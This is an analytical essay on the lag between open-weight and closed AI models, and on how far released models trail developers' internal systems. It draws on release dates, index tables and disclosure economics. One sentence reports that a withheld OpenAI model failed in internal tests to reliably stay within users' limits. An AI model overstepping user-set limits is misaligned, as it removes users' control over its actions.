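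Epoch also leaves out models that lack enough public scores. It gives this as a second reason the true lag may be longer, because the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. But the omissions can also make open models look worse. For example, Epoch's table gives no overall score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models of the spring.

The lag also doesn't account for differences in how much computing the models use. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model on the Progress Index at its highest-scoring effort setting, so an open and a closed model can be level on the chart even when one needs much more computing per answer than the other.

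### Is the gap closing?

*Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) shows that a trend line can easily mislead. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index month by month. It had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026. When he repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. In coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

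Raschka's count, published on 3 December, put the best open model 93 days behind. He used a different index from Dborin's, though from the same company, so his count does not strictly test Dborin's line. It does make it hard to believe that the gap has vanished.

Mozilla announced in July that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. This is a difference in scores, and it could correspond to a lag of weeks or many months, depending on how fast the leading models are improving. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has called its report partly advocacy. Parts of the report are more cautious, including a chart caption that reads "the gap resets every release cycle". If Mozilla's two trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in the second half of 2027 and then overtake them, but the data give little reason to expect either rate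 to hold that long.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) makes a more careful case that the gap is narrowing. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues tested each era's models on benchmarks from that era, because older benchmarks become too easy. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware available when each open model came out. In their account, a closed developer makes an advance at the start of each era, and the others then work out what it did and catch up.

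Three eras allow only two halvings, a short record. Cloutier and colleagues also chose the boundaries and benchmarks in hindsight, partly by personal taste. The biggest problem with using their result to estimate the current gap is that they measure only the time until an open model matches the first closed model of the era. Closed developers may be far ahead by then. Open developers could get faster at copying each new idea and still remain the same distance behind the leader.

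Both British estimates point to some narrowing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, used outside data and found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. In its own hacking tests, AISI found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. But it warned that this result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps made in April by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

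Epoch AI's general series moved slightly in the other direction, from an average lag of three months and 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months and 8 points in early 2026. This is little evidence that the gap widened, because the newer estimate covers a short period and its confidence interval starts at 7 points. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend either. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

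For general ability, the evidence fits a lag that fluctuates around a fairly stable level better than a steady decline. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is much stronger for coding, where Dborin found that it fell by more than a year. For hacking, that evidence is weaker than AISI's figures alone suggest, because Epoch's later result still showed a lag of six to seven months.

### Both clocks start at public release

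All these estimates date a model from the day the public could use it. For judging what developers can do, the more useful date is when each model first reached its score inside the company. If the closed developer had its model for *c* months before release and the open developer had its model for *o* months, then

internal lag = published lag + *c* − *o*

If a closed model existed privately for three months before release and an open one for one month, the lag between the internal systems would be two months longer than the published figure. With those intervals for Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic would have reached the score around 1 June and Moonshot around 4 October. The lag would be about 125 days, nearly twice the 64 that Raschka counted.

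Developers keep most of the real intervals secret, but a few public cases show that they can be long enough to matter. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. That gap of 117 days is about as long as Epoch's average lag, although the version OpenAI released was not necessarily the one it had announced. Open developers also hold models back. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). An analyst who dates GLM-5.3 from the release of its weights therefore makes Z.ai look two weeks slower than it was.

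A change in how long developers hold back models can also be mistaken for a change in their relative capability. If closed developers began to wait three months longer before each release and open developers did not, the published lag would fall by three months without any improvement in open models. The calculation also omits unreleased closed models.

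## How far a release trails its developer's best internal system

Published estimates of lag compare public models from different companies, so they don't measure the gap between one company's best open-weight model and its best internal system. Outsiders usually know little about that system. They can still infer a minimum for the gap, but not a maximum, when a developer also sells a closed model, runs a model as a service before publishing its weights, or later reveals that it had a system it never released.

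### Meta's open and closed models

For years Meta published the weights of its Llama models. In April 2026 it launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, and it now offers both open and closed models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for version 1.2 of Muse Spark on 5 August, and on 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta launched two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October and published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

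The scores below are from the Artificial Analysis index, and the last column is the smallest internal gap consistent with them.

| Date | Index version | Latest open-weight model | Best closed model tested | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2026 | August | Llama 4 Maverick, 14 | Muse Spark 1.2, 57 | 43 |
| 10 August 2026 | August | Muse Glimmer, 35 | Muse Spark 1.2, 57 | 22 |
| 15 October 2026 | 4.3 | Muse Spark Open, 39 | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | 17 |
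| 15 October 2026 | 5 (rescored later) | Muse Spark Open, 25 | Muse Wonder Full, 50 | 25 |

Anyone judging Meta by its downloadable models on 9 August would have seen a 16-month-old model that trailed Meta's own product by 43 points. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the new downloadable model a score of 35, so its release halved the gap overnight, although Meta's capabilities had not changed.

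Most of the remaining 22 points probably reflect size. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes Glimmer as derived from Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and if Muse Spark 1.2 is equally large, Glimmer is about one twenty-seventh of its size. An analyst can therefore learn very little from a small open model about its developer's limits. Alibaba's open Qwen3.6 27B scored 38 in the same comparison, three points more than Glimmer, but an analyst could not tell from that score whether Alibaba's best closed model was ahead of Meta's.

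The two October rows describe the same pair of models. The gap grew from 17 to 25 points because Artificial Analysis changed the questions, so neither number measures capability in a natural unit. The rankings are easier to interpret. On version 5, Muse Wonder Full scores 50, higher than any open-weight model, including Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Muse Spark Open scores 25, well below GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which both score 32. Judged by its open-weight models, Meta was behind three Chinese developers, but its closed model outscored the best open-weight model from each of them.

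Meta published no performance data for Muse Wonder at launch, as TechCentral.ie noted. Until Artificial Analysis tested the model, outsiders had only Meta's claim that it rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

### Where Meta's October gap came from

According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), SiliconANGLE reported that Meta built Muse Spark Open from Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services. Muse Spark 1.2 was available by 5 August, so Meta had the underlying model at least 71 days before it published a version of the weights.

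Meta may have had an early version of Wonder by August, so its best model did not necessarily improve by 17 points in those ten weeks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told a conference on 4 June that the company was already training a stronger model and getting promising results, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026). He did not say whether this was a later version of Spark or the model that became Wonder.

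The internal gap in the earlier equation is what the developer gained while the checkpoint awaited release plus what it gave up by publishing a weaker model than its best. For Meta, the gap was at least 17 points on version 4.3. The public dates don't settle whether most of those points come from the delay, as they would if Wonder was unfinished in August, or from the choice of model, as they would if Meta had a good version of Wonder by then.

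The extra safety training could also have lowered Muse Spark Open's score. We cannot tell from the published index scores, because the scale changed between August, when Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57, and October, when Muse Spark Open scored 39. On GDPval-AA, the office tasks that were then part of the index, Kimi K3's rating fell from 1685 in August to 1534 in a later edition, even though its weights had not changed. To find out, someone would have to run both Meta models on the same tests.

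### OpenAI and Alibaba

Release dates sometimes show that a developer already had a stronger model when it released an open-weight one. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 74.9% for GPT-5. Training and testing a flagship model takes much longer than two days, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5 when it released gpt-oss, and its internal gap on this test was at least 12.5 points. An analyst writing on 5 August could only have compared gpt-oss with models then on sale, such as o3, which scored 69.1%. That comparison gives a gap of 6.7 points, about half as large.

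OpenAI had also disclosed a model stronger than GPT-5 in mathematics. On 19 July it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

On the 2025 AIME, an American competition easier than the Olympiad, OpenAI reported scores of 97.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 99.6% for GPT-5, both using tools. A tester who relied on the AIME would have concluded that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's best internal system in mathematics, although the Olympiad announcement had suggested otherwise less than three weeks earlier.

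Like Meta, Alibaba divides its model family, publishing the weights of many Qwen models and offering its "Max" models only as a service. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has more than a trillion parameters, while the largest open Qwen3 model of the time, a coding specialist called Qwen3-Coder, has 480 billion. Alibaba reported the same score for both on SWE-bench Verified, 69.6%. It allowed Qwen3-Coder up to 500 steps per task for that result, and specialist training presumably helped too. The larger model would probably have come out ahead on a broader set of tests. Alibaba's decision to keep its largest models closed shows that it holds something back, but the gap in ability has to be judged from test scores rather than model size.

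### When the weights follow the service

Several developers now launch a model as a service and publish the same model's weights soon afterwards. The table lists some of these intervals for 2026, ending with Meta's modified model.

| Model | Service available | Weights public | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 |
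| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 29 October | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, then Muse Spark Open | 5 August | 15 October | 71 |

When Moonshot launched the K3 service, it announced the date on which it would release the weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) confirms that Moonshot met that date. IT之家 dates both the launch of K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights one day later than Metro Libre does, presumably because of the time difference, so the interval between launch and release is the same in both. The French company Mistral had promised to release the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, by the end of October, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that it published them on the 29th.

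During such an interval, part of the internal gap is visible. On 3 November, Moonshot's best open-weight model was K3, which scored 44 on version 4.3 of the index, while the company's service was running K3.1 Pro, which scored 55. Moonshot's internal gap was therefore at least 11 points. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights the next day, the gap fell by 11 points, and outsiders could not see how much of it, if any, remained. Like the lag between companies, the internal gap depends heavily on the day an analyst measures it.

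This reasoning assumes that the service runs the same model as the released files. Mistral called its October service a preview, which suggests it might have changed the model before the 29th. Someone with the weights can check by sending the same prompts to the service and to a private copy. If the service returns next-token probabilities, those from the two sources should nearly match when the models are the same. If it returns only text, the tester has to compare many answers. Different chips and number formats cause small discrepancies, so only a consistent difference would suggest that the developer changed the model.

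A short interval between launching a model as a service and releasing its weights is poor evidence that the model is close to the developer's best internal system. Moonshot had already decided to publish K3 when it launched the service, and it could have kept to its 11-day schedule whether or not it had a better model in-house.

### Systems that came to light later

Developers sometimes reveal an unreleased model because they used it to make one they did release. In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025) quotes Meta's description of Behemoth as its most powerful model yet and a teacher (a model whose outputs a developer uses in distillation) for the new ones.

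Behemoth, the private model Meta used as a teacher for Maverick, had nearly two trillion parameters, about five times Maverick's 400 billion. By Meta's own figures, it was only slightly better. It scored 73.7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with Maverick's 69.8%, and 49.4% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, compared with 43.4%. Meta was still training Behemoth, so its final scores might have been higher, but Meta never released it. A private teacher shows that a developer has a better system than the one it released, but in this case the measured gap was 4 to 6 points, on tests where Maverick had plenty of room to improve.

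When DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024, it had an internal model that was well ahead of V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that this model, from the R1 series, generated V3's training examples in mathematics, programming and logic. To measure the benefit, DeepSeek added R1's examples to the training of an older model, V2.5, whose score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%.

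DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.2% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were released 25 days later, solved 79.8%. DeepSeek probably did not have the finished R1 when it wrote V3's training examples, because it built R1 from V3's base model. But a preview called R1-Lite had been on DeepSeek's website since November, and DeepSeek had reported a score of 52.5% for it. So when V3 came out, DeepSeek's best internal system led it on this test by at least 13 points and perhaps by as much as 40. Even thorough testing of V3 that week would have missed the company's main advance of the winter.

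Cases such as GPT-5 and R1 suggest a rough method for judging a gap in hindsight. Let *L* be the number of days between a release and the launch of the developer's next, stronger model, and let *m* be the shortest time in which that developer can take a finished model through testing and launch it. If

*L* ≤ *m*

then the developer already had the stronger model on the day of the earlier release. For gpt-oss and GPT-5, *L* was 2, and the conclusion is certain. For V3 and R1 it was 25, and the conclusion is likely for some version of R1. For K3's weights and K3.1 Pro it was 88, and Moonshot would have had to sit on a finished model for nearly three months in a very competitive market. It had probably started work on K3.1 Pro by 27 July, but it is hard to believe that it had finished.

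The same method can mislead when *m* is large. OpenAI took 117 days to release o3 after announcing it, so a successor that appears four months after its predecessor may already have existed in some form when the predecessor was released.

Closed developers have disclosed the most striking unreleased systems. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. A few days earlier Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within users' limits in internal tests. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected partners. In July Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s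 top AI models* (2026).

These systems show that a developer can keep its strongest model from the public for months even after finishing it and finding uses for it. They are less useful for estimating the typical gap. Mythos has had outside testers, but nobody outside OpenAI has published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, and readers cannot tell from 722 selected manuscripts how often the mathematics model fails. Companies also choose what to disclose, and they have more reason to announce an unreleased model that solves famous problems than one that is slightly better than the current product. The known cases therefore probably overstate the typical gap.

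A developer's internal system can also be ahead of its release in just one subject. Mistral gives selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised version of Large 4, according to news.at. Moonshot similarly has a version of K3.1 Pro whose training included hacking data. Neither company necessarily has a better general model than the one it published.

### Would a company short of chips hold much back?

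American export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. People often argue that, as a result, a Chinese company's best open-weight release must be close to its best internal system. On this view, a company with few chips can train only one large model at a time and needs the same chips to serve customers, so it has to use any model it spends months of computing on.

Some arithmetic supports the claim about large models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as generating text, because the software also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. If Moonshot trained K3's 104 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be

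6 × 104 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 0.4 quadrillion useful operations a second, would need all of them for about 36 days to complete K3's training run. With that many chips, it could not train a second, secret base model as large as K3 without delaying the first or turning customers away. Moonshot's actual number of chips is uncertain, and failed runs and experiments take additional computing time.

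But the argument is flawed because a company needs chips to train a model, but needs no more to keep it private afterward, whereas offering it to millions of customers would take more. A chip shortage slows everything the company builds, which limits how far it can advance while a checkpoint waits for release. The shortage does much less to limit the gap that arises when the company has two finished models and publishes the weaker one.

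A chip shortage can even encourage developers to use unreleased models as teachers, since a company that lacks the chips to serve a large model to everyone has a reason to distil it into a smaller one. Meta's Behemoth is weak evidence for this because Meta has more chips than almost anyone. DeepSeek is better evidence because it was under export controls when it used an internal R1 model to train V3. R1's reasoning training cost about 5% as much as the V3 base model. At that rate, a company that took 36 days to train a base model would need less than two more days to create a large gap in mathematics. Developers now spend a much larger share on post-training, so a comparable advance would probably take longer today.

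Alibaba is also a counterexample, since it is subject to the same controls but keeps its Max models closed. However, it is much larger than Moonshot or Z.ai and may have enough chips that the argument does not apply to it.

Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing with leading technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among those present. The report, carried by The Straits Times, relied on three people familiar with the talks, and none of the companies commented.

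The report shows that officials thought unreleased models worth controlling, but not that those models were far ahead of the public ones. Every active developer has an unreleased model in training, and two of the sources said that any restrictions might apply only to future models. The talks would have made sense even if Z.ai's next model had been only a few points better than GLM-5.2.

The shortage of chips is a good reason to doubt that a company like Moonshot has a secret base model a full generation ahead of its published one, but the company could still have better post-training than it has published, or a model that is stronger in one subject.

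### An estimate for Moonshot

Since nobody outside Moonshot can test its internal systems, the best available method is to extrapolate from its public ones. K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on version 4.3 of the index, and Moonshot launched them 99 days apart, so its published models improved by

11 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.11 points a day.

If Moonshot's internal work was one to three months ahead of K3.1 Pro when it published the model's weights, the internal gap would have been about 3 to 10 points, at 0.11 points per day (30 × 0.11 ≈ 3; 90 × 0.11 ≈ 10).

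A plausible lower estimate of the lag is one month, because the weights came out 12 days after the service began and the service needed some preparation. The upper estimate is three months, about the time between the two models. If Moonshot had been further ahead, it would have had a finished successor before it launched K3.1 Pro.

Adding the gap to K3.1 Pro's score of 55 gives an estimate of 58 to 65 for the internal system on version 4.3. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading public model at the time, scored 58 on that version. Anthropic also had unreleased systems, so the estimate doesn't mean that Moonshot had overtaken it.

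The calculation assumes a steady pace, but K3 was unusually weak at the command line, so its successor's gain overstates the pace of improvement. About 5 of the 11 points came from one command-line test, and Moonshot can correct that weakness only once. Without those points, the pace is about 0.06 points a day, and the gap shrinks to between 2 and 5 points.

Muse Spark's rating on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, rose from 1371 for version 1.1, launched in July, to 1631 for version 1.2 on 5 August, a gain of 260 points in at most five weeks. K3.1 Pro's rating was 312 points higher than K3's after 14 weeks. Meta's gain per day was more than twice as large, though the comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has revised the test in the meantime. Muse Spark 1.2 also scored higher than version 1.1 on a test of factual recall, but it did so by declining to answer more often, and the share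 of questions it answered correctly fell from 41% to 38%.

Progress inside a company is also less smooth than a daily rate implies. A model partway through training can be worse than the current product at long tasks, and a promising run can fail. In the weeks after a launch, a company may have nothing better than the model it has just published, so the gap may be close to zero. If the company has just finished a new base model, the gap may be well above the top of the range. K3.1 Pro reused K3's base, so the interval between the two does not include the larger gain that a new base model can bring.

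The size of the gap also depends on the version of the scale. Meta's two models were 17 points apart on version 4.3 and 25 points apart on version 5, about one and a half times as far. If Moonshot's scores spread out by the same factor, the estimate of 3 to 10 points would become roughly 5 to 15. The true factor depends on where the models are on the scale and what they are good at, so repeating the calculation with version 5 scores for both Kimi models would be better.

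The estimate also applies only to models run within the same limits as a product. For its own research, a company can have a system attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best result, at a price no customer would pay. An internal system's best results could therefore be far above its index score, even with the same weights.

The most serious problem is that the method cannot detect a constant reserve. Suppose Moonshot always publishes a model that is *h* points worse than the best one it has finished. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are its best finished models at the two launches, the published scores are *F*₁ − *h* and *F*₂ − *h*, and the difference between them is

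(*F*₂ − *h*) − (*F*₁ − *h*) = *F*₂ − *F*₁

Moonshot's scores would rise by 0.11 points a day whether the reserve, *h*, was 0 or 20, so *h* can't be estimated from that pace. The true gap would be *h* plus the 3 to 10 points. TechCentral.ie reports that Wang has said Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, so *h* could be most of Meta's gap. An estimate based on the pace of Meta's open models would badly understate what Meta has.

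Moonshot's behaviour suggests that its *h* is small, at least outside hacking. It published the weights of both flagship models within two weeks of putting them on sale, and it competes for users and investors who judge it by those models. This inference would fail if Moonshot kept a private teacher model, as DeepSeek did.

Moonshot's next model will be a partial check. If it arrives soon and is much stronger, Moonshot probably had a good part of it on 4 November. Raschka still ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December, 29 days later, so Moonshot had not yet released an open-weight model that scored higher on his measure. This is slight evidence that it did not have a finished successor waiting, but Moonshot gave customers access to both K3 and K3.1 Pro before releasing their weights, and a finished model could have spent those 29 days in testing.

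## Why developers release or withhold

Whether a developer releases a model close to its best or always holds stronger ones back depends on what it gains and loses by releasing. A released model is good evidence of a developer's best system if the developer mainly wants to impress people, but poor evidence if it mainly wants to protect sales. Economists have long studied the similar decision companies make about whether to prove the quality of their goods or finances.

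### When silence counts as weakness

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, every company will reveal what it knows. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, each company can prove its own quality for free, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If all stayed silent, buyers would expect 50, so any company above 50 would do better by proving its quality. The companies still silent would then lie between 0 and 50, so buyers would expect 25 from them, and those above 25 would do better by proving their quality too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5, 6.25 and so on, until buyers assume the worst of any company that stays silent. Economists call this unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls the argument compelling and intuitive.

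A developer that publishes no model weights may still have weights worth publishing, as Anthropic does. The argument that a silent company has nothing good to disclose fails here because several of its conditions don't hold. Buyers must know that the company has something it could prove, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has finished a stronger model. Everyone must also agree on what counts as good, but a model that is excellent at finding software flaws might please customers and alarm regulators. The CLS Blue Sky article covers cases where a company doesn't know its audience's preferences and silence can be the safest choice.

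Proof must also be free. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when it has a cost, such as the value of what competitors learn. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides, gives the main result, which is a threshold. Managers whose news is at or below it stay silent, and those with better news disclose. Verrecchia's model also allows for investors' dislike of risk, but a simpler version is enough to show how it works. If disclosure costs *c*, a company of quality *y* that discloses is worth *y* − *c*. If every company below some threshold *x* is silent, buyers value a silent one at the average, *x*/2. A company exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so

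*x* − *c* = *x*/2

and *x* = 2*c*. With a cost of 10, companies below 20 stay silent. Silence is still bad news in this model, but buyers no longer assume the worst.

Unlike financial news, weights cost more to publish when the model is better, because a better model is worth more to competitors. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the company's future cash flows, and the weights of a model on sale fit that definition well. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, study a related case, in which disclosure costs more when the company has more private information.

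The other difference is that a developer can prove what its model can do without giving away the weights. It can sell the model as a hosted service, where any customer can test it, or let a government institute run private tests. Publishing the weights after that gives no further proof of the model's quality, except to people who distrust the service. The developer mostly gains goodwill, recruits and users. So buyers have little reason to treat closed weights as a sign of weakness.

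### How states decide what to show

Governments face a similar choice with secret weapons. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot impress a rival, but a rival that learns of it may find a way to counter it. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes reveal such capabilities, although most earlier writing, according to the paper's abstract, held that they have few incentives to do so. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the rival is unlikely to be able to counter it. Both conditions reduce what a state loses by revealing it.

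A developer that publishes weights gives others the capability as well as evidence of it, whereas a navy can reveal that it has a submarine without handing it over. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that revealed military technology will spread, and publishing weights makes that spread certain. A state that wanted only to impress its rivals could keep the weights and offer a hosted demonstration or publish test results, which would be closer to revealing a submarine.

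A display of capability is also ambiguous evidence of strength. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three situations in which states might reveal secret capabilities during a crisis, including when they are compensating for weakness on the battlefield. A developer that is behind its competitors may likewise publish a strong model because it has no better way to get attention.

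### A ceiling on what a company will publish

A small example shows how a rising cost can hide a developer's best work. The numbers are invented. Suppose a company's hosted service has already shown how good its models are, so publishing weights brings a fixed benefit of 20 in goodwill and recruitment. Publishing costs 0.4 times the model's capability, *q*, in lost sales. The company publishes only if

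20 ≥ 0.4*q*

which means that *q* can be at most 50. A company whose best system scores 60 and one whose best system scores 95 both stop at 50. An outsider who tests the published model perfectly still can't tell which company it came from, and would underestimate the first by 10 points and the second by 45. In Verrecchia's model the silent companies are the weak ones, whereas here the company holds back its strongest models.

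A fixed benefit is unrealistic because publishing a useless model earns no goodwill. For a company seeking a reputation, the benefit may rise faster than the cost because the best open-weight model gets most of the attention. The last column of the table assumes a benefit of *q*²/100.

| Capability | Cost of publishing | Net gain with a fixed benefit | Net gain when attention goes to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
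| 30 | 12 | +8 | −3 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | +5 |
| 70 | 28 | −8 | +21 |
| 90 | 36 | −16 | +45 |

With that benefit, the company publishes anything above 40 and gains most from its best model. A desire for reputation therefore reverses the result, as does earning nothing from selling access to models, because publishing then costs the company almost nothing.

The cost also depends on which models other companies have already released for free. If a free model of capability *a* exists, publishing a slightly better one helps competitors very little. If the cost is 0.4 times the lead over that model, 0.4(*q* − *a*), the ceiling becomes *a* + 50. A company with a finished model at 70 would keep it private when nothing else was free, then publish it after a rival released a model at 30. Outsiders would see the company's published capability jump, although its internal systems had not changed.

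### What publishing earns, and what it costs

Openness has brought Chinese developers many users. Hindustan Times reported figures in July 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among models. In May, customers there used about as many tokens on models from the top Chinese laboratories as on models from the top American ones. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, which would make Chinese use about 1.8 times American use. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and some of the Chinese models sold there are closed, so the figures only roughly measure how much openness helps.

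Customers also value control. The same article reports that American government restrictions made Anthropic's Fable unavailable for three weeks, which prompted companies to try open-weight alternatives that no single supplier can switch off. Fortune (2025) quotes Cynthia Siantar of Dyna.AI, who argued that financial firms need models they can audit. Cassandra Goh, chief executive of Silverlake, objected that open models come without the customer support that closed developers offer.

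Trust matters more for Chinese developers than for American ones, because some foreign companies will never send their data to a Chinese company's servers. When such a company downloads a Chinese model, the developer gains a user without losing a sale, so it loses less revenue by publishing. Part of the difference in openness between Chinese and American developers may therefore come from their customers rather than the quality of their models.

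The main drawback of releasing weights is competition from other hosts, since almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash when the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, or 36% less. ChinaTalk (2026) describes Chinese developers as winning trust, adoption and brand recognition "at the cost of revenue".

Developers that are short of computing power lose less by publishing a model's weights. Suppose customers want 100 units of output a day and the developer's chips can produce 60. If publishing sends 30 units of demand to other hosts, 70 remain, and the developer still sells all 60. It may have to lower its price because customers can now go elsewhere, but its sales volume doesn't fall until other hosts take more than 40 units. A shortage of chips can therefore push a company towards publishing a better model than it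 otherwise would, though the company may still keep another model private.

The revenue a developer loses by releasing weights also depends on the price it wants to charge. A company content with a small margin loses little when others host its model, but one that hopes for very large profits has to keep others from hosting its strongest model. Its open-weight releases will therefore probably be weaker than the models it sells.

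### DeepSeek's promise to publish what it runs

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why it releases its models openly in a Chinese interview of July 2024, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He argued that the advantage a company gets from closed models is temporary, and that its lasting advantage is its staff and what they have learned. He said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, that researchers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness earns the company respect, which attracts people to it. He also said that DeepSeek would not follow OpenAI and Mistral towards closed models.

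Two years later, Liang reportedly made a more precise claim to investors, that DeepSeek publishes the same model it deploys and would not publish a worse model while running a better one itself. Ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) includes this among 52 remarks it collects from the meeting, with some changes of wording.

DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (Liu, 2026) draws on a record of more than 34,000 characters. Liu asked the company to verify the record but had received no reply by publication. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* passes on reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the record is at least partly genuine.

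If the claim is true, DeepSeek's open-weight models are much better evidence of its best system than Meta's are of its own. DeepSeek's record mostly supports the claim, with one clear exception. For about two months before it published R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek's website offered R1-Lite, which was better at mathematics than any model the company had released for download.

The claim also covers only the models that DeepSeek offers to users. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which the publisher also describes as unconfirmed, Liang says that DeepSeek builds its models for its own use first and that he wants each new model to help the company develop the next one faster. A company with that aim has a strong reason to use a new model internally as soon as it is useful, perhaps months before it is ready for customers, and DeepSeek could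 do this without breaking its promise.

Liang's account of the business is harder to accept in full. According to Liu, he argued that other companies would find it hard to run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek does. The outside host's price for V4 Flash, 36% below DeepSeek's, is evidence against this unless the host was selling at a loss or running a compressed copy. In the Ifeng notes, Liang says openness doesn't affect DeepSeek because the company wants only a limited profit, but that it would affect a company seeking a hundredfold return. Liu reports that DeepSeek aims to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months.

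There is some evidence that an open developer can make money on those terms. *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's own analysis from February 2025, which put R1's income at $562,027 a day and its profit at 545% of cost, implying daily costs of about $87,000. These figures are theoretical because DeepSeek calculated them as if every token had been sold at R1's full price, and it acknowledged that its real income was much lower. By July 2026, The Information (2026) reported annualised revenue of at least $400 million.

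DeepSeek's incentives have changed since Liang first explained them. In 2024 he had no short-term plans to raise money, but in 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, worth about 50 billion yuan, with around 40% coming from Liang himself. The Information reported plans for a second round of similar size and a possible share listing in Shanghai. Outside shareholders may eventually want larger profits than Liang does, which would make publishing the best model harder to justify.

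Liang's reported commitment to openness was also weaker in 2026 than in 2024. He had earlier made a flat promise, whereas Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* describes the company as likely to keep its most advanced models open. The difference may only reflect a paraphrase. DeepSeek published another V4 Pro checkpoint in August, after the funding round, so the new money did not immediately end its openness.

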